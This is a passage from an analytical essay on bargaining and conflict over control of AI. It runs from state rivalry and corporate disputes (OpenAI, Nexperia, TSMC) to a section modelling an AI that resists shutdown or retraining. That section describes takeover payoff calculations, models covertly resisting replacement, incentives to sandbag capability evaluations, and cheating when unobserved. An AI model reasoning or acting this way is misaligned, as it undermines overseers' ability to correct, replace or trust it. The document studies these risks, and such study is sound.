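These arguments are much weaker if A's lead would leave B with a reasonable share. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that it would. He says a country with AGI still could not safely invade one with nuclear weapons, because it would have to destroy all the weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions. If it required 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance of all of them working would be only 37 percent. The other side could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its plans at random. A missile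 shield would face similar problems, and an enemy could get around it by smuggling in a bomb.

North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, where the side willing to accept more risk wins. By this reasoning, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a state take whatever it liked from a nuclear-armed rival.

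In the example based on Powell's argument, B attacked because it expected only about 10 points in each later period. If its nuclear weapons could guarantee it 40 points per period instead, waiting would be worth 100 + 400 = 500, the same as war, so B would lose nothing by letting A pull ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon answers this kind of claim by arguing that if people may assume AGI has any power the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect against it, and the only rational response would be to destroy all such research immediately, including one's own. This doesn't prove that superintelligence could never defeat a nuclear deterrent. His stronger point is that a leader who tried to defeat one would have to risk losing several cities on a plan that had never been tested.

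He accepts that AI could help a country seize less important territory and find new ways to hurt a rival's population, and that it could set off a dangerous arms race as governments try to restore their deterrents. He is more worried that AGI would help terrorists and other small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

B's beliefs could still cause a war even if Fearon is right about the technology. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, emphasises that a government may attack because it expects a rival's AI to be decisive, whether or not it would be. But he also notes that China's leaders might not want to attack an American project. They might prefer to let the United States build AGI first, steal what they can and then put it to better use.

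Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also conclude that preventive war is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. That would reverse the usual roles, making A the attacker.

Powell's argument helps explain why A might attack. Suppose A already has AGI, would win a war now with probability 0.9, and has eleven periods left. If war would lose it 50 points, attacking now is worth 990 − 50 = 940 to A. If B is about to catch up, a war next period would be worth only 500 − 50 = 450. Waiting would then guarantee A at most 100 + 450 = 550 points, so A does better to attack while it is ahead. A would also have AGI to help it fight, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack without it. The same few months could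 therefore be dangerous for both states, because B fears A's lead and A fears losing it.

### Planning to intervene

*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), drew attention to the possibility that the United States would be the state left behind. CNAS is a Washington think tank, and the study's author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. The study assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, without predicting whether or when it will arrive, and examines how this would affect competition between the United States and China.

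The study questions whether AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a country would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence, and might sometimes fail. It also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. Its recommendations include diplomatic channels with China, better tracking of progress towards AGI, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. It also advises officials to run an exercise exploring when and how they might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It does not name a method of intervention, and the exercise could just as well persuade officials that intervening would be a mistake.

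Stokes went further at an online event. He said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, which could include espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. He was advising them to prepare for a decision and did not call for an attack.

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, mocks the study as a plan to bomb China's data centres. But the passages he quotes describe how a state that had fallen behind might try to sabotage the leader's AGI, either by physical infiltration or by cyberattacks, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wildeford and Delaney are less confident that cyberattacks would avoid such retaliation, given American policy on nuclear responses.

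Chinese officials, too, could easily mistake studying an attack for advocating one. Those who saw only the headlines might conclude that Washington was preparing to strike. That would give them a reason to hide their projects, which would make it harder for the United States to tell how close China was to AGI.

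## Fights for control of AI companies and chip supply

People have fought over who controls an AI company and over chips that whole industries depend on. These disputes are smaller than a peacetime bombing of a data centre to stop a rival's AGI project, which nobody has yet carried out. They have produced sworn testimony, court rulings and company accounts, which make it easier to judge what damage each side could have done and whether it intended to.

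### OpenAI's board and its staff

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a commercial arm to raise money but left the nonprofit's board in charge. According to Fortune (2023), investors had to accept that the founding charter "always comes first". In the charter, OpenAI states that its main duty is to humanity and promises to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The directors were therefore not supposed to put the company's survival above all else.

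On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. One of the four, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had written a 52-page memo for the other three, accusing Altman of lying and of setting his executives against each other. Sutskever described the memo under oath in October 2025 and said he kept it from Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). Helen Toner, another of the four, testified in 2026 that no single cause had led to the removal. Fortune (2026) quotes her describing "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

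After the board removed Altman, the executive team met the directors and told them that OpenAI would not survive unless he returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, though she said it even more directly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would have agreed, but at the time his answer was definitely no.

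OpenAI's staff complained in an open letter that the directors had said that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission" (reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*). By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to quit and join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the remaining directors brought Altman back and resigned. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he was trying to save the company.

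Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to create an AI project for Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and anyone else who left. California Insider reports that he testified he wanted to prevent a complete collapse, which would also have endangered Microsoft's investment. The offer made the staff's threat much easier to believe, because they could have continued similar work at Microsoft. They still had a reason to prefer a settlement, because many were due to sell OpenAI shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

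The directors also looked for a way to keep the company from collapsing without Altman. Sutskever testified about brief talks on a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, which ended because of "practical obstacles". He said Toner had suggested the merger. She publicly denied arranging the call with Anthropic, according to Marketing AI Institute, and disagreed with his recollection of what the other directors had thought.

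Later that week, the board gave in and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley left the board, while Adam D'Angelo, the fourth director who had voted to remove him, stayed. Taylor (2023), writing as the new chair, said he would serve alongside D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman returned without his board seat and accepted an outside investigation. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

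Toner's remark could have expressed a sincere preference, but it also makes sense as a bargaining move, because denying that a harm would matter can weaken the threat of it. If the directors really saw the end of OpenAI as acceptable, the staff had little leverage over them.

The settlement doesn't show whether the directors preferred a collapse to Altman's return without any checks. Suppose they valued a collapse at 0 and his return under new independent directors at 30. They would have accepted the settlement whether they valued his unchecked return at −20, which would make them destruction-preferring, or at 10, which would not. Sutskever's preferences are clearer. He signed the letter demanding that all the remaining directors resign, so he was prepared to accept almost total defeat to keep the company alive.

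The directors also lacked the power to destroy what worried them, and letting OpenAI collapse would mostly have destroyed their own influence. Microsoft already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology, and if the staff had moved there, they could have built similar systems without a nonprofit in control. If the directors valued that outcome at −40, they would have preferred even Altman's unchecked return.

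The staff's threat to withhold their work looks like ordinary bargaining, though on an unusual scale, because they stated their terms and stayed once they had most of what they wanted.

### Nexperia: a company in two halves

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, ships more than 110 billion products a year, according to its *Update on company developments* (2025). These are cheap, standardised parts rather than AI processors, but carmakers need them for headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes. The Chinese company Wingtech acquired full ownership of Nexperia between 2018 and 2020.

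Nexperia's European plants make wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits. A plant in Dongguan, in southern China, turns many of them into finished chips. It handled about half of Nexperia's volume before the dispute, according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025). The head of the Chinese unit puts its share of shipments at about 70 percent. The European side could stop sending wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese side could hold back finished chips. Either side could badly damage the business, including its own part.

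On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that included Wingtech. The next day the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952, to keep Nexperia's production capabilities available to Europe. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government accuses Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. On 4 October China's Commerce Ministry responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations.

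Three days later, a Dutch court took control of Nexperia away from Wingtech. Some of Nexperia's directors had gone to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes over how companies are run. The chamber suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Wingtech's subsidiary still owned those shares but could no longer vote with them.

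The company then split. Caixin's *Nexperia’s China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025) reports that on 18 October the Chinese unit told its employees to reject instructions from abroad. On 26 October the Dutch side stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the local managers had not paid for them. The managers disputed this. The Dutch side also accused them of misappropriating company seals, which authorise documents in China, and of telling customers to pay into unauthorised bank accounts.

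Carmakers had to find other suppliers quickly. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and Nissan warned that its supply of Nexperia parts remained uncertain.

The Chinese export restrictions were a good bargaining tool because they caused harm that Beijing could stop. After a trade deal with the United States, China began allowing exports again through exemptions. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order, calling China's steps "a show of goodwill". But Wingtech wanted its shareholder rights back, and Caixin (2025) reports that the company called the suspension inadequate because the court's measures remained in force.

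The minister could not have traded those measures away, because the court had acted separately and the government insisted on the court's independence. This resembles Schelling's advice to hand a decision to someone with different incentives. Beijing could pressure the Dutch government through European carmakers, but the judges did not have to respond. The disadvantage was that the government couldn't offer Wingtech what it most wanted.

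In February 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's Enterprise Chamber found valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia's management had acted properly, and ordered an investigation. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* mentions a badly handled conflict of interest and signs that Zhang, under the threat of sanctions, had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues. It also says the rift between the company's two halves had severely disrupted production.

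Both halves have since become less dependent on each other. The Chinese unit has found other wafer suppliers and restarted work at Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and using outside manufacturers. This reduces both the harm each can do to the other and what they would gain from a deal. Suppose the whole company is worth 100 points, and each half alone would have been worth only 10 in October 2025. Staying apart would then have wasted 80 points. If a year of investment has raised each half to 35, staying apart now wastes only 30.

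In November 2026 Wingtech revealed what it said was a proposal from the court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia. Under this "Two Circles" plan, Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, which outside investors would control. Wingtech rejected the plan as expropriation. The officials accused Wingtech of misrepresenting confidential talks, and said they were not currently trying to divide the company or preparing to sell a majority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

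Wingtech could have refused out of self-interest, without any spite. It already controls the Chinese half in practice, which is worth 35 points in the example. If a minority stake in the rest were worth 10, the plan would give it 45. If it keeps fighting, it holds on to the 35 and has some chance of recovering the whole 100. Ignoring legal costs and fines, fighting is the better choice if Wingtech puts that chance above about 15 percent.

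The officials have their own reason not to give in, since they argue that export controls in several countries could threaten Nexperia's ability to operate if Wingtech regained control. If they are right, total defeat would be little different for them from the destruction of the business, but a compromise over ownership could still avoid both.

Courts have made the Nexperia dispute harder to settle because each side has a court that supports it. In August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia assets worth about CNY 2.1 billion, or $300 million. On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. Nexperia is also seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a rival supply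 chain. Wingtech denies the allegations, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

Both sides have suffered heavy losses. Nexperia recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, though its revenue barely fell (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026). By mid-November, Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70 percent of their value in 2026 (Yicai Global, *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*). But the subsidiaries that Nexperia wrote off still make chips. The Amsterdam court found that Wingtech had acted to weaken the officials' position, which is different from wanting to ruin the company. Both sides have damaged the joint business while trying to keep as much of it as possible, so the dispute is poor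 evidence that either prefers destruction.

### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, including the processors that train leading AI models. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. In a war over the island, China would be A and Taiwan, possibly backed by the United States, would be B.

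McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, proposed that Taiwan and the United States plan to make the island damaging for a conqueror to hold, not merely unattractive. The title comes from a Chinese saying that no egg stays whole when the nest falls. The plan's central threat was to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. China's high-tech industries would then lack vital chips during the war and for years afterwards. McKinney and Harris thought this threat more believable than an American threat to fight a nuclear-armed power.

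They recognised that China's leaders would have to be certain the chip plants would be destroyed. They suggested an automatic mechanism that would start once an invasion was confirmed, and plans to evacuate skilled chip workers to the United States. An automatic system would remove the temptation to spare the plants at the last moment, but it would share the weakness Kahn saw in his doomsday machine, since a false alarm could wreck much of Taiwan's economy. It might also do nothing against a blockade, which could cut off the island without an invasion.

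The best objection to blowing up TSMC's plants is that an invasion would stop them anyway. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its plants depended on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, spare parts and software. Chen Ming-tong, head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, made the same argument that October and said there was no need to blow the plants up.

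Suppose China values taking Taiwan at 100 points for political reasons and capturing working chip plants at another 20. It has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would set it back 40 points whether or not it won. If it expects to capture working plants, invading is worth 0.6 × 120 − 40 = 32 points. If it expects the plants to be ruined, invading is still worth 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20 points, so losing the plants wouldn't be enough to deter it.

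The threat would work if China also lost 30 points because its own industries could no longer buy Taiwanese chips. Invading would then be worth −10. But if war would stop the plants even without explosives, China already faces those losses, and a plan to demolish the plants would not deter it further. The plan matters only if China believes it could otherwise get the plants running again reasonably soon.

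In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced chipmaking machines. ASML is the Dutch company that makes these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print very small circuits. According to the report, ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this ability after American officials raised concerns, and the Dutch government had run simulations of an invasion.

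Remote disabling would not depend on large numbers of local people to carry it out, so it would avoid the difficulty Hitler faced in 1945. It might also be reversible, which would make an accident less disastrous. But it could let people outside Taiwan make the decision. A foreign government could persuade ASML to shut the machines down, for example, and the Taiwanese would suffer the consequences.

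American politicians have already caused resentment in Taiwan by discussing the destruction of its chip factories. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, said in March 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. Two months later, Congressman Seth Moulton said that one idea being debated was to tell China that the United States would blow up TSMC if China invaded Taiwan, though he did not present it as his own proposal. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official on the same panel, called it a terrible idea and warned of a $2 trillion loss to the world economy in the first year. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that his armed forces would not tolerate anyone bombing the island's facilities.

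Later that year, David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* that chips would not decide whether China invaded, and that such threats damaged Taiwanese trust in the United States. This loss of trust weakens the proposal even as deterrence, because Taiwan's defence depends on people being willing to fight, and they may be less willing if they think their main ally values the factories more than it values them.

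Nothing in this history shows that Taiwan prefers destruction to losing control. Its officials have rejected blowing up the plants, and *Broken Nest* was an attempt to make the threat credible because a defeated Taiwan would have strong reasons to leave them intact. O'Brien came closer to expressing such a preference when he said he would rather see the plants lost than under Chinese control, since their loss would also badly hurt the United States. But he no longer held office, and such a promise is easy to make years before a war. If a US government did hold this preference, China would have to worry about an opponent that could destroy the plants without having to live in Taiwan afterwards.

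### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government showed how much pressure a state can put on an AI company without seizing or destroying anything. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials worried that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned both models off for all customers to make sure it complied.

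Two weeks later, the department restored some trusted users' access to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) describes the order as part of a bitter four-month standoff between the company and the administration.

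The government could have seriously damaged Anthropic by keeping the models offline, especially since the company had just filed confidentially to go public. Anthropic could have retaliated by publishing the models' weights. That would have ended the government's hope of controlling who used them, and would probably have ruined the company too. No public account suggests that Anthropic threatened this or anything like it.

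Turning the models off for Americans too spread the harm to people whose complaints the government might notice. Axios describes the blackout as deeply jarring for developers. This may have helped Anthropic if users blamed the government, but compliance is enough to explain the wider shutdown.

Anthropic had good reasons to settle. If it lost 5 points for each week offline and would lose 10 by accepting the security commitments, it would do better to accept them as soon as it expected the shutdown to last more than two weeks. The government could also restore access in return.

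Anthropic also never faced a loss of control that would have tested its preferences. OpenAI's directors lost their seats and Wingtech lost its voting rights, but Anthropic kept its weights, its staff and its right to decide what to build next. A demand for control of the weights, or for a say in how Anthropic trained its models, would have been a much harder test.

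## When the party losing control is an AI system

Those disputes were over control of AI. An AI system with its own goals could also be a party to a dispute. A would be the developer, about to shut down or retrain the system, and B would be the AI. Whether B would rather destroy something than give in depends on what it wants.

### What its goals would have to be

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a reward for every period it keeps working. Suppose it earns one point per period, values each period 1 percent less than the one before, and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown in each. If it cooperates, it expects about 50 points in total. If it seizes control and ends the risk of shutdown, it gets 99 points minus its losses in the takeover, so seizing control is better for it than cooperating if those losses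 are below about 49 points.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, it would need about a 51 percent chance of success to justify trying, even if trying had no other downside. He also assumes that the AI doesn't mind harming people. An AI with a strong enough aversion to harming people would have no reason to try.

This AI wants to survive, but it does not prefer destruction to shutdown. If it values both shutdown and general ruin at 0, and staying in control at 100, its critical risk is exactly 1. It would accept almost any risk of ruin to avoid immediate shutdown, but it would gain nothing by making ruin certain.

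The AI would prefer ruin only if it cared about what happens after it loses control. Suppose it wants to minimise animal suffering and its developer plans to retrain it to run factory farms. It might value retraining at −50 and ruin at 0, which gives it a critical risk of 1.5. A spiteful AI could also rank ruin above losing control. Partial agreement with people lowers the critical risk. If the AI's replacement would achieve 40 percent of what it wants, giving way is worth 40 and the critical risk falls to 0.6.

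There is some evidence that models resist replacement. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites two studies from the winter of 2024–25 in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that systems with different goals would replace them, and acted covertly to prevent it. Those models are now obsolete, and they were trying to preserve themselves or their goals, not to ruin anything. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Anthropic partly blames its models' misaligned behaviour on dystopian science fiction in their training data. A model could therefore threaten ruin because AIs in stories do, without a settled preference for it.

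### Why a deal would be hard to reach

An AI that prefers a deal to conflict may still fail to get one. Goldstein argues that private information and commitment problems would both be worse between AIs and people than between states.

People and an AI system may disagree so much about their relative strength that no split satisfies both, as in Fearon's model. A high score on a test of AI abilities does not show how likely the system is to win a conflict, and there have been no earlier conflicts to learn from. Biological weapons may be useless against software. AI systems can also behave unexpectedly in new situations, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same facts. People might also be overconfident if they think of AI as a tool that could never fight back.

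Goldstein recommends measuring more accurately what AI systems can do. But Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that if people will halt any AI that seems too capable, every capable AI has a reason to seem less capable than it is. This includes an AI with good intentions, if it values continuing its work. He therefore advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone.

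An AI's promises are hard to believe because its abilities can grow quickly, sometimes in jumps, which puts people in the position of a state whose rival is pulling ahead. Some compromises would change who is stronger. An AI that accepts an off-switch is weaker in every later dispute, as are people who let an AI improve itself. The developer's promises are also hard to believe, since whoever controls the off-switch can break them at any time.

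Goldstein also worries that a conflict would be hard to limit. In his example, each side gets 40 points if both hold back and 10 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 30. So each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. States can use borders, or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, to signal where they will stop. An AI may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return, and its data centres may be in human cities.

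His suggestions include giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, and publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster that people would destroy if an AI destroyed the city. The list would be a weak deterrent if the AI kept copies of itself elsewhere, because losing a cluster would then hurt it much less than losing a city would hurt people.

### Rights to trade

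Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law could make cooperation worthwhile. They start with an AI that has no legal rights and whose owner may delete it at will. An "attack" by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an attack by the AI means trying to disempower people permanently.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
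| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects to be deleted.

A right not to be deleted might help. Suppose the law makes people treat an obedient AI somewhat better, so that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to a fight worth 1,000, and people prefer using it to leaving it alone. This would no longer work if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, because people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient and would end up with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Such a right also transfers value from people to the AI, so the AI would expect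 them to withdraw it eventually.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 points to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 points, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack, so both sides have a reason not to attack.

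This calculation gives distant trades the same value as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally mean only that more trades were needed, but if every trade has the same payoff, discounting can make any number of trades insufficient. If the AI faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown after each trade, an endless series of trades is worth only 300 points to it. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, that chance would have to be below 0.06 percent. Salib and Goldstein call their numbers schematic and expect the gains from trade to become enormous, which would raise the value of the series. Even so, a right to trade is worth little to an AI that expects its owner to delete it soon.

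Each side also has to expect the other to cooperate, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. If a lifetime of trade is worth 10,000 to each side, either should trade if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that the other will. If trade is worth only 5,100, each side needs to be at least 91 percent sure that the other will trade.

Property could help a hostile AI prepare for a later attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore withhold rights to self-improvement, unsupervised copying and privacy, and penalise AIs that used their wealth to become more dangerous. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes legal entities for AI systems, adds that a hostile AI would try to acquire resources anyway, and that courts could at least confiscate what it held openly. This is a good reason to prefer visible wealth to hidden wealth, but it applies only while the AI is weak enough for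 a court to control.

### When the AI no longer needs people

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat people at almost no risk and had nothing to gain from trading with them. They think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful. Even an AI that was better than people at everything could gain by leaving them the less valuable work, unless both needed the same scarce input, such as energy.

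People could also threaten to destroy what the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead-hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Here the AI would be A, the party about to take control, and humanity would be B. Most ordinary computing uses other chips, so the system might hurt an AI badly while doing people only modest harm, which makes it a good threat by Nash's formula. The threat would weaken once the AI had enough chips or could make its own in secret.

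A threat to punish an AI must also be one that people would carry out. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that wants zinc and can buy or steal it. People will punish theft only if doing so hurts them less than letting it go. If they would lose 10 points from the theft and 30 from punishing it, the AI can steal without being punished.

Mohseni asks how long such leverage could last against an AI that does not care about people at all. He considers two sources of leverage, the share of the AI's output that depends on human help and the share that people could destroy in a conflict. For people to get what they need, the two must add up to more than the share of resources that would leave them as well off as they were before AI.

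Suppose people need 20 percent of resources to stay as well off as before, the AI can produce 90 percent of its output without them, and they could destroy another 5 percent. Their leverage is 15 percent, less than they need, so the AI will not accept a deal that gives them that much. If the AI needed them for 30 percent of its output, their leverage would be 35 percent and such a deal would be possible. If its output grew tenfold while the damage people could do stayed the same, that 5 percent would shrink to 0.5 percent.

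The two sides might still make peace on terms that leave people worse off than if they had never built the AI, because a conflict would be even worse. Mohseni argues that legal rights do not solve this. Once trade with people is worth less to the AI than breaking the law, someone must force it to comply. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on that AI's goodwill instead. He allows that an AI able to get everything it wants elsewhere might leave people alone. But he recommends binding AI systems to future terms while people can still halt their development, since a later bargain would reflect the AI's greater power.

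### Whether an AI could trust an offer

An AI's developer controls almost everything it sees, and often tests it in simulations without telling it. An offer to pay the AI for admitting bad intentions could easily be another test. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that she expects AIs to be wary of deals for this reason. Salib added that an AI that confessed might be in a weak bargaining position, since its developer would probably retrain it or refuse to release it.

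In an early experiment, researchers from Redwood and Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do, in some cases offering up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. It accepted the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated the money. However, offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering it a chance to take its objections to Anthropic's head of model welfare. The experiment tested only one old model, but it suggests that hearing a model's objections might sometimes achieve as much as paying it.

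Some researchers want developers to adopt honesty policies that would require them to mark genuine offers with a label they never use in tests and to compensate AIs they have deceived. Developers who paid AIs for evidence of past scheming could encourage more of it, because an AI could scheme in order to have evidence to sell. Giving in to every threat attracts bluffers in much the same way.

### Paying an AI that dislikes risk

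Trust matters less if the AI wants only a modest payment. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AI systems so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Such an AI would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Its developer could pay it not to rebel, even if training had failed to give it the intended goals.

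In Forethought's preferred formula, wealth of *w* dollars is worth 1 − *e*<sup>−α*w*</sup> to the AI, where α measures its dislike of risk. However rich it becomes, this value never reaches 1. Let *p* be the chance it gives a rebellion of succeeding, *q* the chance it gives people of paying as promised, and suppose that it gets nothing if either fails. It prefers payment once the offer exceeds

ln(*q*/(*q* − *p*))/α,

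where ln is the natural logarithm. An offer can be large enough only if *q* is greater than *p*, so the AI must think payment more likely than a successful rebellion.

If α is 0.01, *p* is 50 percent and *q* is 51 percent, about $394 is enough. That equals a continuing wage of roughly 10 cents a day for an AI that discounts the future at 10 percent a year. If *q* rises to 80 percent, the total falls to about $98. By contrast, if success meant controlling the whole universe, an AI that valued every dollar equally would refuse a 51 percent chance of controlling anything less than about 98 percent of the universe.

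The deal fails if the AI is too confident that it would win a rebellion. If it puts its chance of success at 99 percent and the chance that people will pay it at 95 percent, no sum is large enough. Forethought expects less powerful AIs to come first, including earlier versions of the same system. They would be less sure of winning, and people could pay them to reveal their real goals or to help make later systems safe.

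Payment may also fail with an AI that prefers destruction. The formula assigns a failed rebellion a value of 0, but suppose the AI values destruction at 0.6 because destruction would stop a replacement it dreads. Even an offer of unlimited wealth is worth only 0.51 to the AI if it sees a 51 percent chance of being paid. It would choose destruction unless people offered to change their plans for the replacement.

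Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. An extremely cautious AI would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than accept a 51 percent chance of $394. Forethought thinks developers have plenty of room between the extremes. If α, the measure of risk aversion, is 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment rises to about $3.9 million, which could still be worthwhile for a very capable AI. Copies of the AI may not care whether other copies get paid, so Forethought recommends paying each one. It is cautiously optimistic that training could produce such risk-averse preferences, but it has only sketched methods and has not shown that they work on a system capable of rebelling.

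### Granting what is cheap to grant

Some unintended preferences would cost even less than 10 cents a day to satisfy. An AI might want a high score on each task, for example, and some models have seemed to want to avoid retirement or to keep expressing themselves on a blog afterwards. One proposal is for developers to grant such wishes as long as they do not catch the AI undermining their control. An AI that wants only a high score gains nothing from rebelling if it will get the score anyway. Like Forethought's AI, it would rebel only if it thought rebelling was more likely to get it what it wants than relying on its developer's promise.

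Withholding the score could make matters worse. If the AI cheats to get it and developers punish only the cheating they notice, the AI may learn to cheat only when they are not looking. An AI that is sure of its score might put more effort into work that people cannot easily check. But it might also put in less effort overall, so developers would need to test guaranteeing the score first, perhaps reserving a small bonus for good work.

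Developers also have to find out what the AI wants, and it may deny having any preferences of its own. The greater danger is that it also has ambitious goals. If 90% of its unintended motivation is a wish for high scores and the rest is a wish for lasting power, satisfying the wish for high scores leaves the wish for power with more influence over what it does. The AI would still lose its guaranteed score if its developers caught it seeking power, but that may not deter it if it expects to succeed.

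## Guarantees and shares that make losing acceptable

A developer can sometimes satisfy an AI with very little, as long as the AI believes the offer. A also has to make its offers believable to B, its human rival. A may be happy to leave B alone after winning, or to give B part of the prize, but B has to believe that A will still do so when nobody can force it to.

### How much protection is enough

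Suppose B values losing without protection at −100, destruction at −60 and losing with protection at 0. If B thinks the protection will hold with probability *q*, conceding is worth −100(1 − *q*) on average, which is better than −60 once *q* is above 0.4. B would therefore concede even if it thought the protection was somewhat more likely to fail than to hold. In general, the threshold is

(destruction − unprotected loss)/(protected loss − unprotected loss).

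If destruction would hurt B less, B needs more confidence. At −20 instead of −60, the threshold rises to 0.8.

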